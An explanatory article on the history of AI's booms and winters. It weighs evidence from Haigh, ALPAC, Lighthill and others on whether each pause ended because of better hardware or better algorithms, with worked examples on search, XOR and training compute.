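# Why AI progress has come in booms and pauses, and whether each boom needed new hardware or new algorithms

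## What does it mean to say that AI advances in booms and pauses?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem or following a conversation. *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh, dates the field strictly from 1955, when John McCarthy of Dartmouth College coined the name in a proposal for a summer workshop. Since then, the field has gone through several waves of excitement and disappointment. A boom is a period in which results, money and attention all grow fast. A pause is a period in which AI's abilities appear to stop improving, whatever happens to funding. An AI winter, a phrase that a conference panel popularised in 1984, is a period of reduced funding and interest. A winter need not be a pause, since programs can keep improving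 while funding is low.

According to a common account, AI has repeatedly progressed quickly for a while and then appeared to stop, and each stop ended only when better computers, better algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out) or both made further progress possible. The standard example is deep learning, the method behind the present boom, which on this account had to wait because twentieth-century computers were too weak for it.

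The rule bundles together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. **Alternation.** Periods of rapid progress in AI alternate with pauses.
2. **Timing.** Each pause ended after an advance in hardware or algorithms.
3. **Precondition.** Without that advance, the next boom could not have happened.

The claim that AI progress alternates between booms and pauses would be false if programs kept improving through the years of low funding. There would then be no pauses to explain, because only funding and mood would have changed.

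Timing is the easiest of the three to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Computers became faster in every decade after the 1950s and researchers kept publishing new algorithms, so some advance precedes every boom and every slump. The timing claim is informative only if its defenders name a particular advance and show what researchers could do only after it. Even then, "hardware or algorithms" is a broad category. It mainly excludes pauses that ended because of more money, more data or a change in fashion.

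The precondition claim is the hardest to test because it concerns a history that did not happen. Testing it requires working out what researchers could have achieved with the older machines or methods, which dates alone cannot show.

### Where the rule comes from

People who repeat the rule in its general form cite a handful of sources, chiefly *Artificial intelligence and the future*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist William Clocksin. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), an anonymous encyclopedia-style article, draws on the same paper but makes a much weaker claim. It lists possible reasons why AI had fallen short of human-level intelligence since 1956. One is that computers lacked enough memory or processing power. Another is that the field's concepts were flawed and researchers might need to change them. The article's only quotation from Clocksin relates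 to this second explanation. It takes up an observation by Joseph Weizenbaum, an early critic of AI, that intelligence shows itself "only relative to specific social and cultural contexts", and faster chips would do little to address that dependence on context.

A second paper cited for the rule, *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James, 2020), is about chip design. It credits the improved performance of AI systems to high-performance computers and to the mass collection of labelled data, meaning examples paired with the right answer. This remark is about recent progress, and it includes a cause, data, that the rule leaves out.

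So these citations seem to give the rule little support. A tentative explanation for slow progress seems to have turned into a general rule about how every pause ends as people repeated it. The rule may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the historical record.

Other writers describe the same ups and downs but claim less. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, writes of "alternating enthusiasm and disillusionment" about AI's science, its technical accomplishments and its effects on society. This describes people's opinion of the field, which could alternate even if progress were steady. An essay in Technology's Stories, an online publication on the history of technology, divides AI's history into three booms and ties the first to the optimism that followed the spread of electronic computers after the Second World War. It gives at least as much room to the promises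 that researchers in the first two booms made often and rarely kept, and argues that the field would not have had its funding without them.

### Preconditions, sufficient causes and triggers

A precondition is something an event could not have happened without. A sufficient cause brings the event about whenever it is present. A trigger sets the event off at a particular moment, once everything else is in place.

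A bonfire illustrates the difference between a precondition, a trigger and a sufficient cause. Dry wood is a precondition because soaked logs will not catch, but it is not sufficient, since a stack of it can sit in a shed for years without burning. The match is the trigger, and it explains why the fire started at nine on Saturday evening. That particular match was not necessary, because a lighter would have worked just as well. Dry wood, air and a flame are sufficient together.

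An advance in computing could play any of these roles in a boom. If faster machines were a precondition, they explain why the boom did not come earlier, but not why it came when it did. If they were the trigger, something else might have started the same boom, possibly sooner. People usually state the rule in a way that confuses the two. "Progress resumed when better computers arrived" sounds like a claim about a trigger, while "progress could not resume until better computers arrived" is a claim about a precondition.

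The first AI boom depended on computers, though one of the ideas that started it did not. According to Haigh, the arrival of the programmable electronic computer stimulated the Dartmouth workshop. It is hard to see how a boom in AI programs could have happened without machines to run them. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, first worked through their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, on paper. Simon told students that over Christmas the pair had "invented a thinking machine".

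### Two ways of building AI, and how to count the work

In symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules as symbols, and the program reasons by applying the rules. The Logic Theorist, for example, searched a tree of possible chains of deduction for a proof, using rules of thumb to cut off branches that looked unpromising. An expert system is a symbolic program whose rules come from human specialists in a narrow field. An expert system that checks computer orders might have a rule that adds a cable whenever an order includes a disk drive without one.

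A neural network has no hand-written rules for its task. It consists of simple units in layers, and each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. A unit with three inputs computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the strengths of the connections they arrive on. The unit then applies a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The w's and b are parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. What the network does depends on their values.

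Training a network means using examples to find good values for its parameters, which usually start out random. The computer feeds in an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. When a network has several layers, it is not obvious how much a parameter near the input contributed to an error at the output. Backpropagation calculates this, starting from the last layer and moving back to the first. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

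One arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, counts as one FLOP (short for floating-point operation). The basic step of a neural network is to multiply and then add, which James likewise counts as two operations. Working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. For a network that uses each parameter once per example, this gives a rule of thumb for training compute, the total number of FLOP that training takes:

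training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of examples processed)

A network with 10,000 parameters that processes 100,000 examples therefore needs about 6 billion FLOP. A computer that performs a million operations a second would finish in 100 minutes. For a network a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as many examples, the same computer would need about 190 years. Whether twentieth-century computers could do deep learning therefore depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data.

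A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, particularly for video games. GPUs suit neural networks because the units within a layer don't depend on one another, so the chip can compute them at the same time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do up to about 83 trillion FLOP per second at a common level of precision. At that speed, the 100-minute job takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

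Haigh notes that early AI researchers, most of them working on symbolic programs rather than neural networks, already needed the biggest and most expensive computers available, because they were attempting things at the limit of what computers could do. But the two approaches rose and fell at different times. Neural network research was more prominent through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but during the 1970s and 1980s other researchers cited it much less than symbolic work. Today "AI" refers almost exclusively to neural networks. A single curve of "AI progress" hides the fact that one approach can do well in a decade when the other does poorly.

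### Four things people measure

People who speak of an AI boom may mean growth in what programs can do, in funding, in public attention, or in the number of people working in the field.

Of these measures, ability matters most to the rule, but it is the hardest to measure for the early decades. The cleanest evidence is a series of results on the same test, and early AI has little of that. Its best-known achievements were demonstration programs that, according to Haigh, worked only in very specific situations and then stayed in textbooks for generations. What counts as AI has also changed. People largely stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence once programs could beat grandmasters, and later theorem-proving programs were not called AI, though they were far more capable than the Logic Theorist. Counting only what is called AI therefore misses some of the progress.

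Funding is better documented. Corporations, for instance, were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI by 1985. But budgets reflect what funders expect from AI, and funders can expect too much or too little.

AI can get far more attention than its abilities warrant. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into English. Newspapers hailed it as a "bilingual machine", but the demonstration covered only 49 selected sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words.

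The size of the research community is a fourth quantity, which can change independently of the others. Haigh reports that the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 in 1978. Most of those years fall within the period conventionally called the first AI winter.

Several of these sometimes rise together, which makes them easy to confuse. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes how, in the mid-1980s, attendance at AI conferences rose sharply and a wave of North American startups formed after early successes with expert systems. The boom then collapsed and the field fell into a trough. Attendance and startups are evidence about people and money, but they cannot show whether the programs stopped improving after the collapse.

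### A timeline, 1956 to 2026

This table uses the conventional dates for the AI winters, which follow funding and mood more than what AI systems could do. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh denies that the first winter happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brings together the founders of the field. |
| 1966 | A US advisory committee finds machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Government support collapses. |
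| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks. |
| 1973 | James Lighthill's report to the British authorities criticises AI for missing its grand objectives. |
| **About 1974–1980** | **First AI winter (conventional dates)** |
| Early to mid-1980s | Companies adopt expert systems. Interest in neural networks revives. |
| **From about 1987** | **Second AI winter (conventional date).** The market for specialised AI computers collapses. |
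| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network running on GPUs, wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol. |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. |
| 2020 | OpenAI develops GPT-3, a language model that performs many tasks without specific training for each. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public. |
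| 2026 | The boom continues. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says its GPT-6 Astra model opens the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. |

Historians disagree on when the second winter ended. Some say it lasted until about 2000, while others see enthusiasm recovering from a low point in the early 1990s. Either way, the years just before 2012 were neither a winter nor a boom, so the two don't strictly alternate. By these dates there have been only three booms and two winters, which is a very small sample, and the booms vary widely in length. The first lasted about 18 years, the second lasted about seven, and the third, which began in 2012, has lasted 14 so far.

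## Did AI research really stop during the winters?

The usual dates of the two AI winters are based on funding and mood, so they don't show whether research itself stopped. The answer differs between the 1970s and the years after 1987, and it depends on whether we measure ability, funding, attention or people.

### The 1970s

Most of the evidence against a first winter comes from Haigh. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he found two sets of figures on the size of the AI community over time, neither of which is consistent with a slump.

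Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. The group had roughly doubled in the four years before 1973, growing about 19% a year, so its growth sped up slightly in what people now call the darkest part of the first winter. SIGART also grew faster than computing in general, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

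The other series comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common between 1970 and 1980. Haigh found only one stall, in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

Haigh argues that many histories describe a collapse, even though the field was growing, because the people who shaped how its history is told worked in the few places that lost funding. In the 1960s the main funder was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly outspent all other backers of AI worldwide combined. MIT and Stanford received most of ARPA's AI money, without competitive review or any commitment to specific results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose, and its money came with more conditions. Many accounts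 blame the Lighthill report of the same year, but Haigh thinks it is unclear how an attack on one British laboratory could have caused an international collapse.

Researchers from the elite laboratories, and their students, were also the most likely to give keynote talks and write memoirs. At the main international AI conference in 1977, six of the nine invited papers came from three of the Dartmouth founders, their former students, or a student of one of those students. Meanwhile, AI research was spreading to many universities that had never had a large ARPA contract to lose.

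This plausibly explains why people remember a winter, but it doesn't show whether total funding fell. Haigh gives no total for AI spending in the 1970s, and a few large laboratories may have lost more or less than all the smaller ones gained.

Membership is also a weak guide to the ability of AI programs. SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI community as "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields". A database programmer who joined in 1976 out of curiosity would have increased the membership without improving any AI program. Book mentions have a similar problem because they include mentions in books that attacked AI, several of which appeared in this period.

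Haigh's membership figures show that people did not abandon the field, but his description of the research is much gloomier. He writes that progress came "slowly and painfully", with methods that worked in some cases and failed in others. So AI's abilities could have stalled in the 1970s even as the community tripled.

### The slump after 1987

Nobody seriously disputes the second winter, and Haigh calls it the real one. At the end of 1987 DARPA (formerly ARPA) abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and turned its computing programme towards numerical supercomputers. Startups could no longer find investors as the expert-systems industry collapsed. In universities, AI grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs.

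Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to its lowest point around 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), but many of the people at these conferences were not researchers. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran one of the two largest conferences, and its 1988 meeting still had 5,588 paying attendees and 96 vendors, as Clancey and Mazzetti reported in *AAAI News* (1988). Only 14% of attendees gave their occupation as research scientist, and another 8% were deans, professors or teachers. Managers made up 13%, and engineers, programmers and analysts about 24%. Attendance in the 1980s therefore partly measured how many companies were looking to buy AI, and it could fall a long way without many scientists leaving the field.

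The association's accounts suggest this is roughly what happened. Gross profit from its exhibition fell from $380,086 in 1987 to $11,093 in 1992, and profit from its tutorials, the paid courses that ran alongside the conference, fell from $594,434 to $87,283. According to AAAI's minutes, the treasurer told the association's council in March 1993 that exhibition revenue had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas. Membership had also been falling for two years.

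The date of the recovery depends heavily on which conferences one counts. Haigh puts the full recovery of combined attendance in the early 2010s, but by then researchers had spread across about a dozen specialised conferences. Attendance at the AAAI meeting had still not recovered by 2016, four years after AlexNet, when it drew 1,289 people, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. That was less than a quarter of its 1988 attendance.

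Funding seems to have returned well before conference attendance did. AAAI's page on its 1999 conference describes the year as a "great time to be in AI", with jobs and funding both increasing. AAAI had reason to sound optimistic because it was promoting its own meeting, but the description is hard to reconcile with a winter that lasted until 2010.

Mentions in books fell for the longest time. Using the same Google tool, Haigh found that by 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling. "Expert system", which had been just as common in the late 1980s, fell even faster.

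Some of this decline came from relabelling, since a count of the words "artificial intelligence" leaves out work done under other names. At the 1984 panel that popularised the phrase "AI winter", the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". This largely came true. Companies kept automating decisions with hand-written rules but called the result "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning".

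AI teaching and publishing held up much better than the name "AI" did. In 1991 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society listed AI and robotics among the ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. The AI Index (2017), a Stanford project that tracks AI activity, found that the number of AI papers published each year had grown more than ninefold since 1996, compared with sixfold for computer science as a whole. Part of that growth came during the boom after 2012, but the AI Index also found that publishing and student enrolment had been rising steadily since 2000, about a decade before investors took notice.

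### South Korea's contrary trend

The slump was also regional. The number of South Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" grew steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, as Shin (2018) showed in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*. The growth began with a group of computer scientists who came home from the United States, mostly in 1985, and founded the country's first AI association. They knew how American enthusiasm had turned to disappointment, and they warned against hype in public lectures.

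Both government and industry paid for the work. The military government wanted to make computers accessible to everyone, and a growing democracy movement wanted technology that served ordinary people. Most Koreans could not easily use a computer that required English, so the researchers tried to make computers read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Its 24 letters combine into characters that often look very similar. By 1994 the Korean research community was hosting an international conference on neural networks, with 300 papers from twenty countries.

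Shin's keywords are broad, since "brain" and "neuro" would also pick up works on medicine, and Shin grants that promising attempts did not always lead to valuable results. The evidence is more about people and money than about ability, but it still counts against the view that AI had reached a technical limit everywhere. Korean researchers could read the same published algorithms as everyone else, and their country was not at the forefront of computer technology. If inadequate machines and methods were enough to drive funders away in the United States, they should have done the same in Korea.

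Part of the Korean growth was probably catch-up, since a newcomer can grow for years by learning what others already know, even when the leading research is not advancing. A defender of the rule could point to this, but the timing of the growth then depends on returning graduates, national politics and a local problem that needed solving, none of which is part of the rule.

### What improved during the second winter

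Speech recognition is the clearest case of an AI technology that kept getting better. IBM took it up in the 1970s while looking for new uses for its mainframes, the large computers it sold to companies and governments. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM relied on statistics, while most researchers then believed that a program needed extensive knowledge of grammar and the world to work out which words someone had spoken.

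The core of the group's system was a hidden Markov model, which treats the spoken words as hidden causes of the recorded sounds. In general terms, for a recorded sound A, a recogniser of this type looks for the sequence of words W that makes this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that a person saying W would produce the sound A. P(W) is the probability that a person would say W, which the program estimates from how often one word follows another in ordinary text. Suppose the word after "I want" sounds equally like "to", "two" and "too". If the training text contains "want to" 600 times, "want two" five times and "want too" once, the program chooses "to" without using any rule of grammar.

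Estimating these probabilities takes a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. Haigh reports that IBM's best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions.

By 1984, IBM's speech recognition system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. If a night is ten hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say, the system ran about 7,000 times slower than the speaker. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, built by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon speech teams, could turn continuous speech into usable text on a home computer and more or less keep up with the speaker. Most of the roughly fifteen years between the two systems fell within the second winter.

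This is strong evidence against the claim that AI abilities generally stopped improving. It is also evidence that hardware mattered, because Haigh says cheaper processors and storage freed statistical language processing from the mainframe. But under the rule, better hardware ends a pause, whereas in speech recognition it produced years of improvement while AI as a whole was still out of favour.

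In the late 1980s IBM extended its statistical methods to translation, a field that had lost its American government support after the critical report of 1966. A statistical translator learns which words and phrases tend to correspond by comparing the same texts in two languages. Haigh calls the results "equally spectacular", though he gives no scores. By about 1992 statistical methods had also replaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

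IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, although ARPA had classed its own speech programme of the 1970s as AI. Leaving this work out because of its label would hide real progress, as it would with the later theorem-proving programs.

Researchers also made progress on how programs should handle uncertainty. Early AI logic treated every statement as definitely true or definitely false. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which link facts by probabilities and update those probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a patient has either flu or a cold, with equal probability, and flu causes a fever in 90% of cases while a cold causes one in 10%. If the patient has a fever, the program raises the probability of flu from 50% to 90%. Within a few years researchers from both the symbolic and the neural-network camps had taken up probabilistic methods,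 which featured prominently in the standard textbook from 1995.

Nobody in AI won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Pearl won it in 2011, largely for work from the 1980s. The gap is therefore better evidence of AI's low standing than of a lack of results.

In games, the human champion provides a fixed standard for measuring progress. According to the AI Index, a program called BILL beat the highest-ranked American player of the board game Othello by 56 to 8 in 1989, and Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion in 1997. A draughts program, Chinook, beat the world champion in 1995. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years later than some computer scientists of the 1950s had predicted. All three world champions lost within a few years of the lowest point in conference attendance.

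The date of a win over a champion doesn't show how steadily programs had been improving before it. Deep Blue's victory means that chess programs improved a great deal between the 1950s and 1997, but the date alone doesn't establish that they improved during the 1970s. The Othello results are slightly more informative because they are eight years apart, though BILL might already have been good enough to beat the world champion in 1989.

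A more serious objection is that all these achievements were narrow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later led MIT's AI laboratory, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and said that nobody talked about replicating the whole of human intelligence any more. On this view, progress towards general intelligence did stop, and dictation software doesn't show otherwise. The objection has some merit, since a chess program cannot take dictation. But the expert systems of the early 1980s were at least as narrow, and everyone counts those years as a boom, so narrow results should count as progress in the 1990s too.

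### Why the charts show a gap

Popular charts of AI history nevertheless show these years as unproductive. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected sixteen charts of AI "summers" and "winters" from journal articles, blogs and presentations, including the one in Menzies's 2003 article. They rescaled each chart to run from −10 to +10 and overlaid them. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

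None of the sixteen charts includes the Semantic Web, a plan that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, set out with two colleagues in 2001. They wanted to label the information on web pages so that programs could reason about it. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would then arrange meetings or make purchases. The plan drew on logic and knowledge representation, both core subjects of symbolic AI, and attracted a great many researchers. A Google Scholar search for "software agents" finds 463 publications from 1990 to 1994, 6,320 from 1995 to 1999 and 15,700 from 2000 to 2004.

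Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that historians overlooked this work partly because of how people classified it. The ACM's subject index puts the Semantic Web under information systems. Ora Lassila, one of Berners-Lee's two co-authors, has suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation.

The omission is a good reason to distrust the charts as a record of research activity. It is a much weaker reason to distrust them as a record of what AI could do, because the agents never worked as Berners-Lee and his colleagues had hoped. The publication counts are also rough, because Google Scholar includes duplicates and passing mentions, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen acknowledge.

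Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's method probably also makes the charts look more dramatic and more unanimous than they are. Every chart gets a −10 somewhere, so a mild dip counts as much as a total collapse. The sixteen charts are also not independent observations if their makers borrowed from one another, which seems likely given Haigh's view that online summaries, including Wikipedia's, did more than scholarly history to spread the idea of a 1970s winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. Anyone who starts from that definition and sees funding fall will record a fall in progress too, without having checked it.

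### Which measures paused, and when

| Measure | About 1974 to 1980 | After about 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Tightened at a few elite laboratories. The overall trend is unclear. | Fell in the United States, with signs of recovery by 1999. Rose in South Korea. |
| Attention | Grew, judging by mentions in books. | Fell from the late 1980s until at least 2010. |
| People | Grew quickly. | Conference attendance fell from 1986 to about 1999. Professors and courses mostly stayed. |
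| Ability | Uncertain. | Kept improving in speech recognition, translation and games. |

The first part of the rule, that booms and pauses alternate, therefore holds for money and attention after 1987, but not for what AI systems could do in those years. For the 1970s, the evidence is too thin to decide.

A narrower version of the claim may still be right, because particular methods can stall even when the field as a whole does not. The companies that sold expert systems failed in the same years that statistical speech recognition was improving, and different people had developed the two using different techniques. The rule might then describe one approach at a time, starting with the symbolic programs of the first boom.

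## What stalled the first wave, slow computers or unsuitable methods?

By the mid-1970s, people who otherwise disagreed about AI shared the view that its progress had been disappointing. The Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who doubted that AI was a coherent field, wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that most AI researchers felt let down by the previous twenty-five years. John McCarthy rejected much of Lighthill's criticism in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974), but still called AI research "only moderately successful". Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that human performance seemed "as elusive as ever" in most areas.

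These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that the methods of the first boom had run into trouble. Lighthill blamed a mathematical obstacle that faster computers could not remove, Moravec blamed slow computers, and McCarthy thought important ideas were missing.

### Combinatorial explosion

Many early symbolic programs worked by search. A chess program tried a move, then each possible reply, then each reply to that. A theorem prover tried each deduction its rules allowed. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, a problem called combinatorial explosion. A program with b choices at each of d steps faces b^d paths, so ten choices per step give a thousand paths after three steps and a trillion after twelve.

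Faster computers help surprisingly little. Suppose a program can just finish searching d steps ahead in the time available. A computer k times faster can examine k times as many paths, which takes it s steps further:

k × b^d = b^(d + s), so s = log k / log b

The original depth d drops out, so the gain is the same however far the program could already see.

| Choices per step | Extra steps from a computer 1,000 times faster | Extra steps from a computer 1,000,000 times faster |
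|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 35 (roughly chess) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 35, with ideal pruning | 3.9 | 7.8 |

A step in chess is one move by one player. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) treats a game as 80 steps with 35 choices at each, which gives about 10¹²³ paths. The last row of the table assumes alpha-beta pruning, a technique that skips moves once the program has found a reply that rules them out. With b choices at each of d steps, pruning at best cuts the number of paths from b^d to b^(d/2), so the program can search twice as far ahead for the same work, such as eight steps instead of four. Getting from four steps to eight with hardware alone would require a computer 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, times faster.

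Hardware still mattered in the long run. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the computing power that a given sum could buy rose about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the twentieth century. That would let a chess program search two to four steps further ahead every two decades. This growth eventually helped Deep Blue, which relied heavily on fast search, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But the formula predicts that better hardware brings slow, steady gains, which would not end a pause suddenly.

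In the early 1970s, theoretical computer scientists showed that a large family of problems, including school timetabling, is NP-complete, which gave a deeper reason for pessimism. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed timetable has clashes, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid timetable in every case. "Quickly" here means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A quick method for any one NP-complete problem would also give a quick method for all the others. Haigh recounts that AI researchers who applied this analysis to planning, learning and reasoning found that the key problems seemed to be NP-complete or worse.

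Until then, researchers could hope that the combinatorial explosion came from crude search methods and that a better algorithm would remove it. NP-completeness made it look very unlikely that any algorithm could avoid the explosion in every case, but it concerns the hardest cases. A real school's timetable may be easy to find, so researchers could still make progress on particular problems by exploiting their special features.

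### What a one-layer perceptron cannot compute

Neural networks ran into a limit unrelated to computer speed. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine funded by the US military. Haigh describes a 400-pixel camera that fed a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. The perceptron learned by adjusting its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff proved that if some setting of the weights gets every example right, this procedure will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

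Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that for many tasks no such setting exists. The simplest is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, a function known as XOR. Take a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and no otherwise. To be right in all four cases, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- Neither input is on, so the answer is no: b ≤ 0
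- Only the first is on, so the answer is yes: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second is on, so the answer is yes: w₂ + b > 0
- Both are on, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two "no" inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right. Putting more output units side by side doesn't help, because each unit's output still depends only on its own weighted sum.

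A second layer solves the problem. One unit in the middle, or "hidden", layer switches on when x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.5, which happens if at least one input is on. Another switches on when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1.5, which happens only if both are on. The output unit then outputs yes if the first hidden unit is on and the second is off.

Those weights are easy to choose by hand, but a network has to learn them from examples. The examples give the correct output but not what the hidden units should have done, so Rosenblatt's procedure cannot determine which hidden unit to correct. Units that jump from off to on make this worse, because a slight change to one weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show which direction is better. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, gets around this by using units that respond smoothly.

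Computers of the 1960s could have trained a network this small. It has nine parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each example, so 10,000 passes through the four examples would take 6 × 9 × 40,000, or about 2.2 million, operations. A computer that did a million operations a second would need a few seconds. Researchers had enough computing power for XOR but lacked a training method. A network large enough to recognise photographs would need far more computing power.

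### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its US government funding before the rest of AI ran into serious trouble, and slow computers were not the main reason. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded the research for about a decade, and in 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which assessed machine translation mainly as a practical investment.

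ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output made it more readable but expensive. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while a government service that used human translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better work.

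ALPAC printed samples from four translation systems. One translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets". Another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian has one word for both "cell" and "cage" and one for both "tissue" and "fabric". Running the same programs on a faster computer would not have corrected these errors.

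ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation needed basic knowledge that researchers did not yet have. He expected advances in computers to make it affordable if researchers ever got it to work.

Yngve was probably right about the methods of the 1960s, but he also thought that a computer would have to understand a text to translate it properly. IBM's statistical translation systems of the late 1980s got good results without hand-written knowledge of what the words meant. They needed large amounts of text in two languages and a lot of computing, both of which were hard to get in 1966. So hardware would probably have held back the method that eventually worked, but it didn't hold back the systems that ALPAC examined.

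ALPAC wanted some research to continue, and its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. But Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. He adds that the decline had started earlier. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had already ended, and Georgetown's had received no funding since 1963. One project, at the University of Texas, continued until 1975. ALPAC put total government spending over the decade at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million went to translation research in the United States.

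### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a request for a better computer helped lead to the Lighthill report. AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted the Science Research Council, which funded them, to buy a PDP-10, the machine that most American AI laboratories used. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about the cost and already felt that British AI had not delivered what it promised. The historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council asked Lighthill for an unbiased outside view but steered him strongly. Haigh goes further and says that the council wanted to justify cutting off Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

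Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He supported work on practical automation and work that used computers to study the brain. He condemned most of the work in between, a category he called "Building Robots". It covered programs that imitated a human skill without doing anything useful, including those that played games or stacked imaginary blocks.

Lighthill argued that the general cause of the disappointment was that researchers had not recognised the implications of combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The formula for extra search steps supports this claim.

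Lighthill still thought hardware mattered. He complained that programs used a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes. Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could converse about blocks on a table, impressed him, but it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation. He expected combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider subject.

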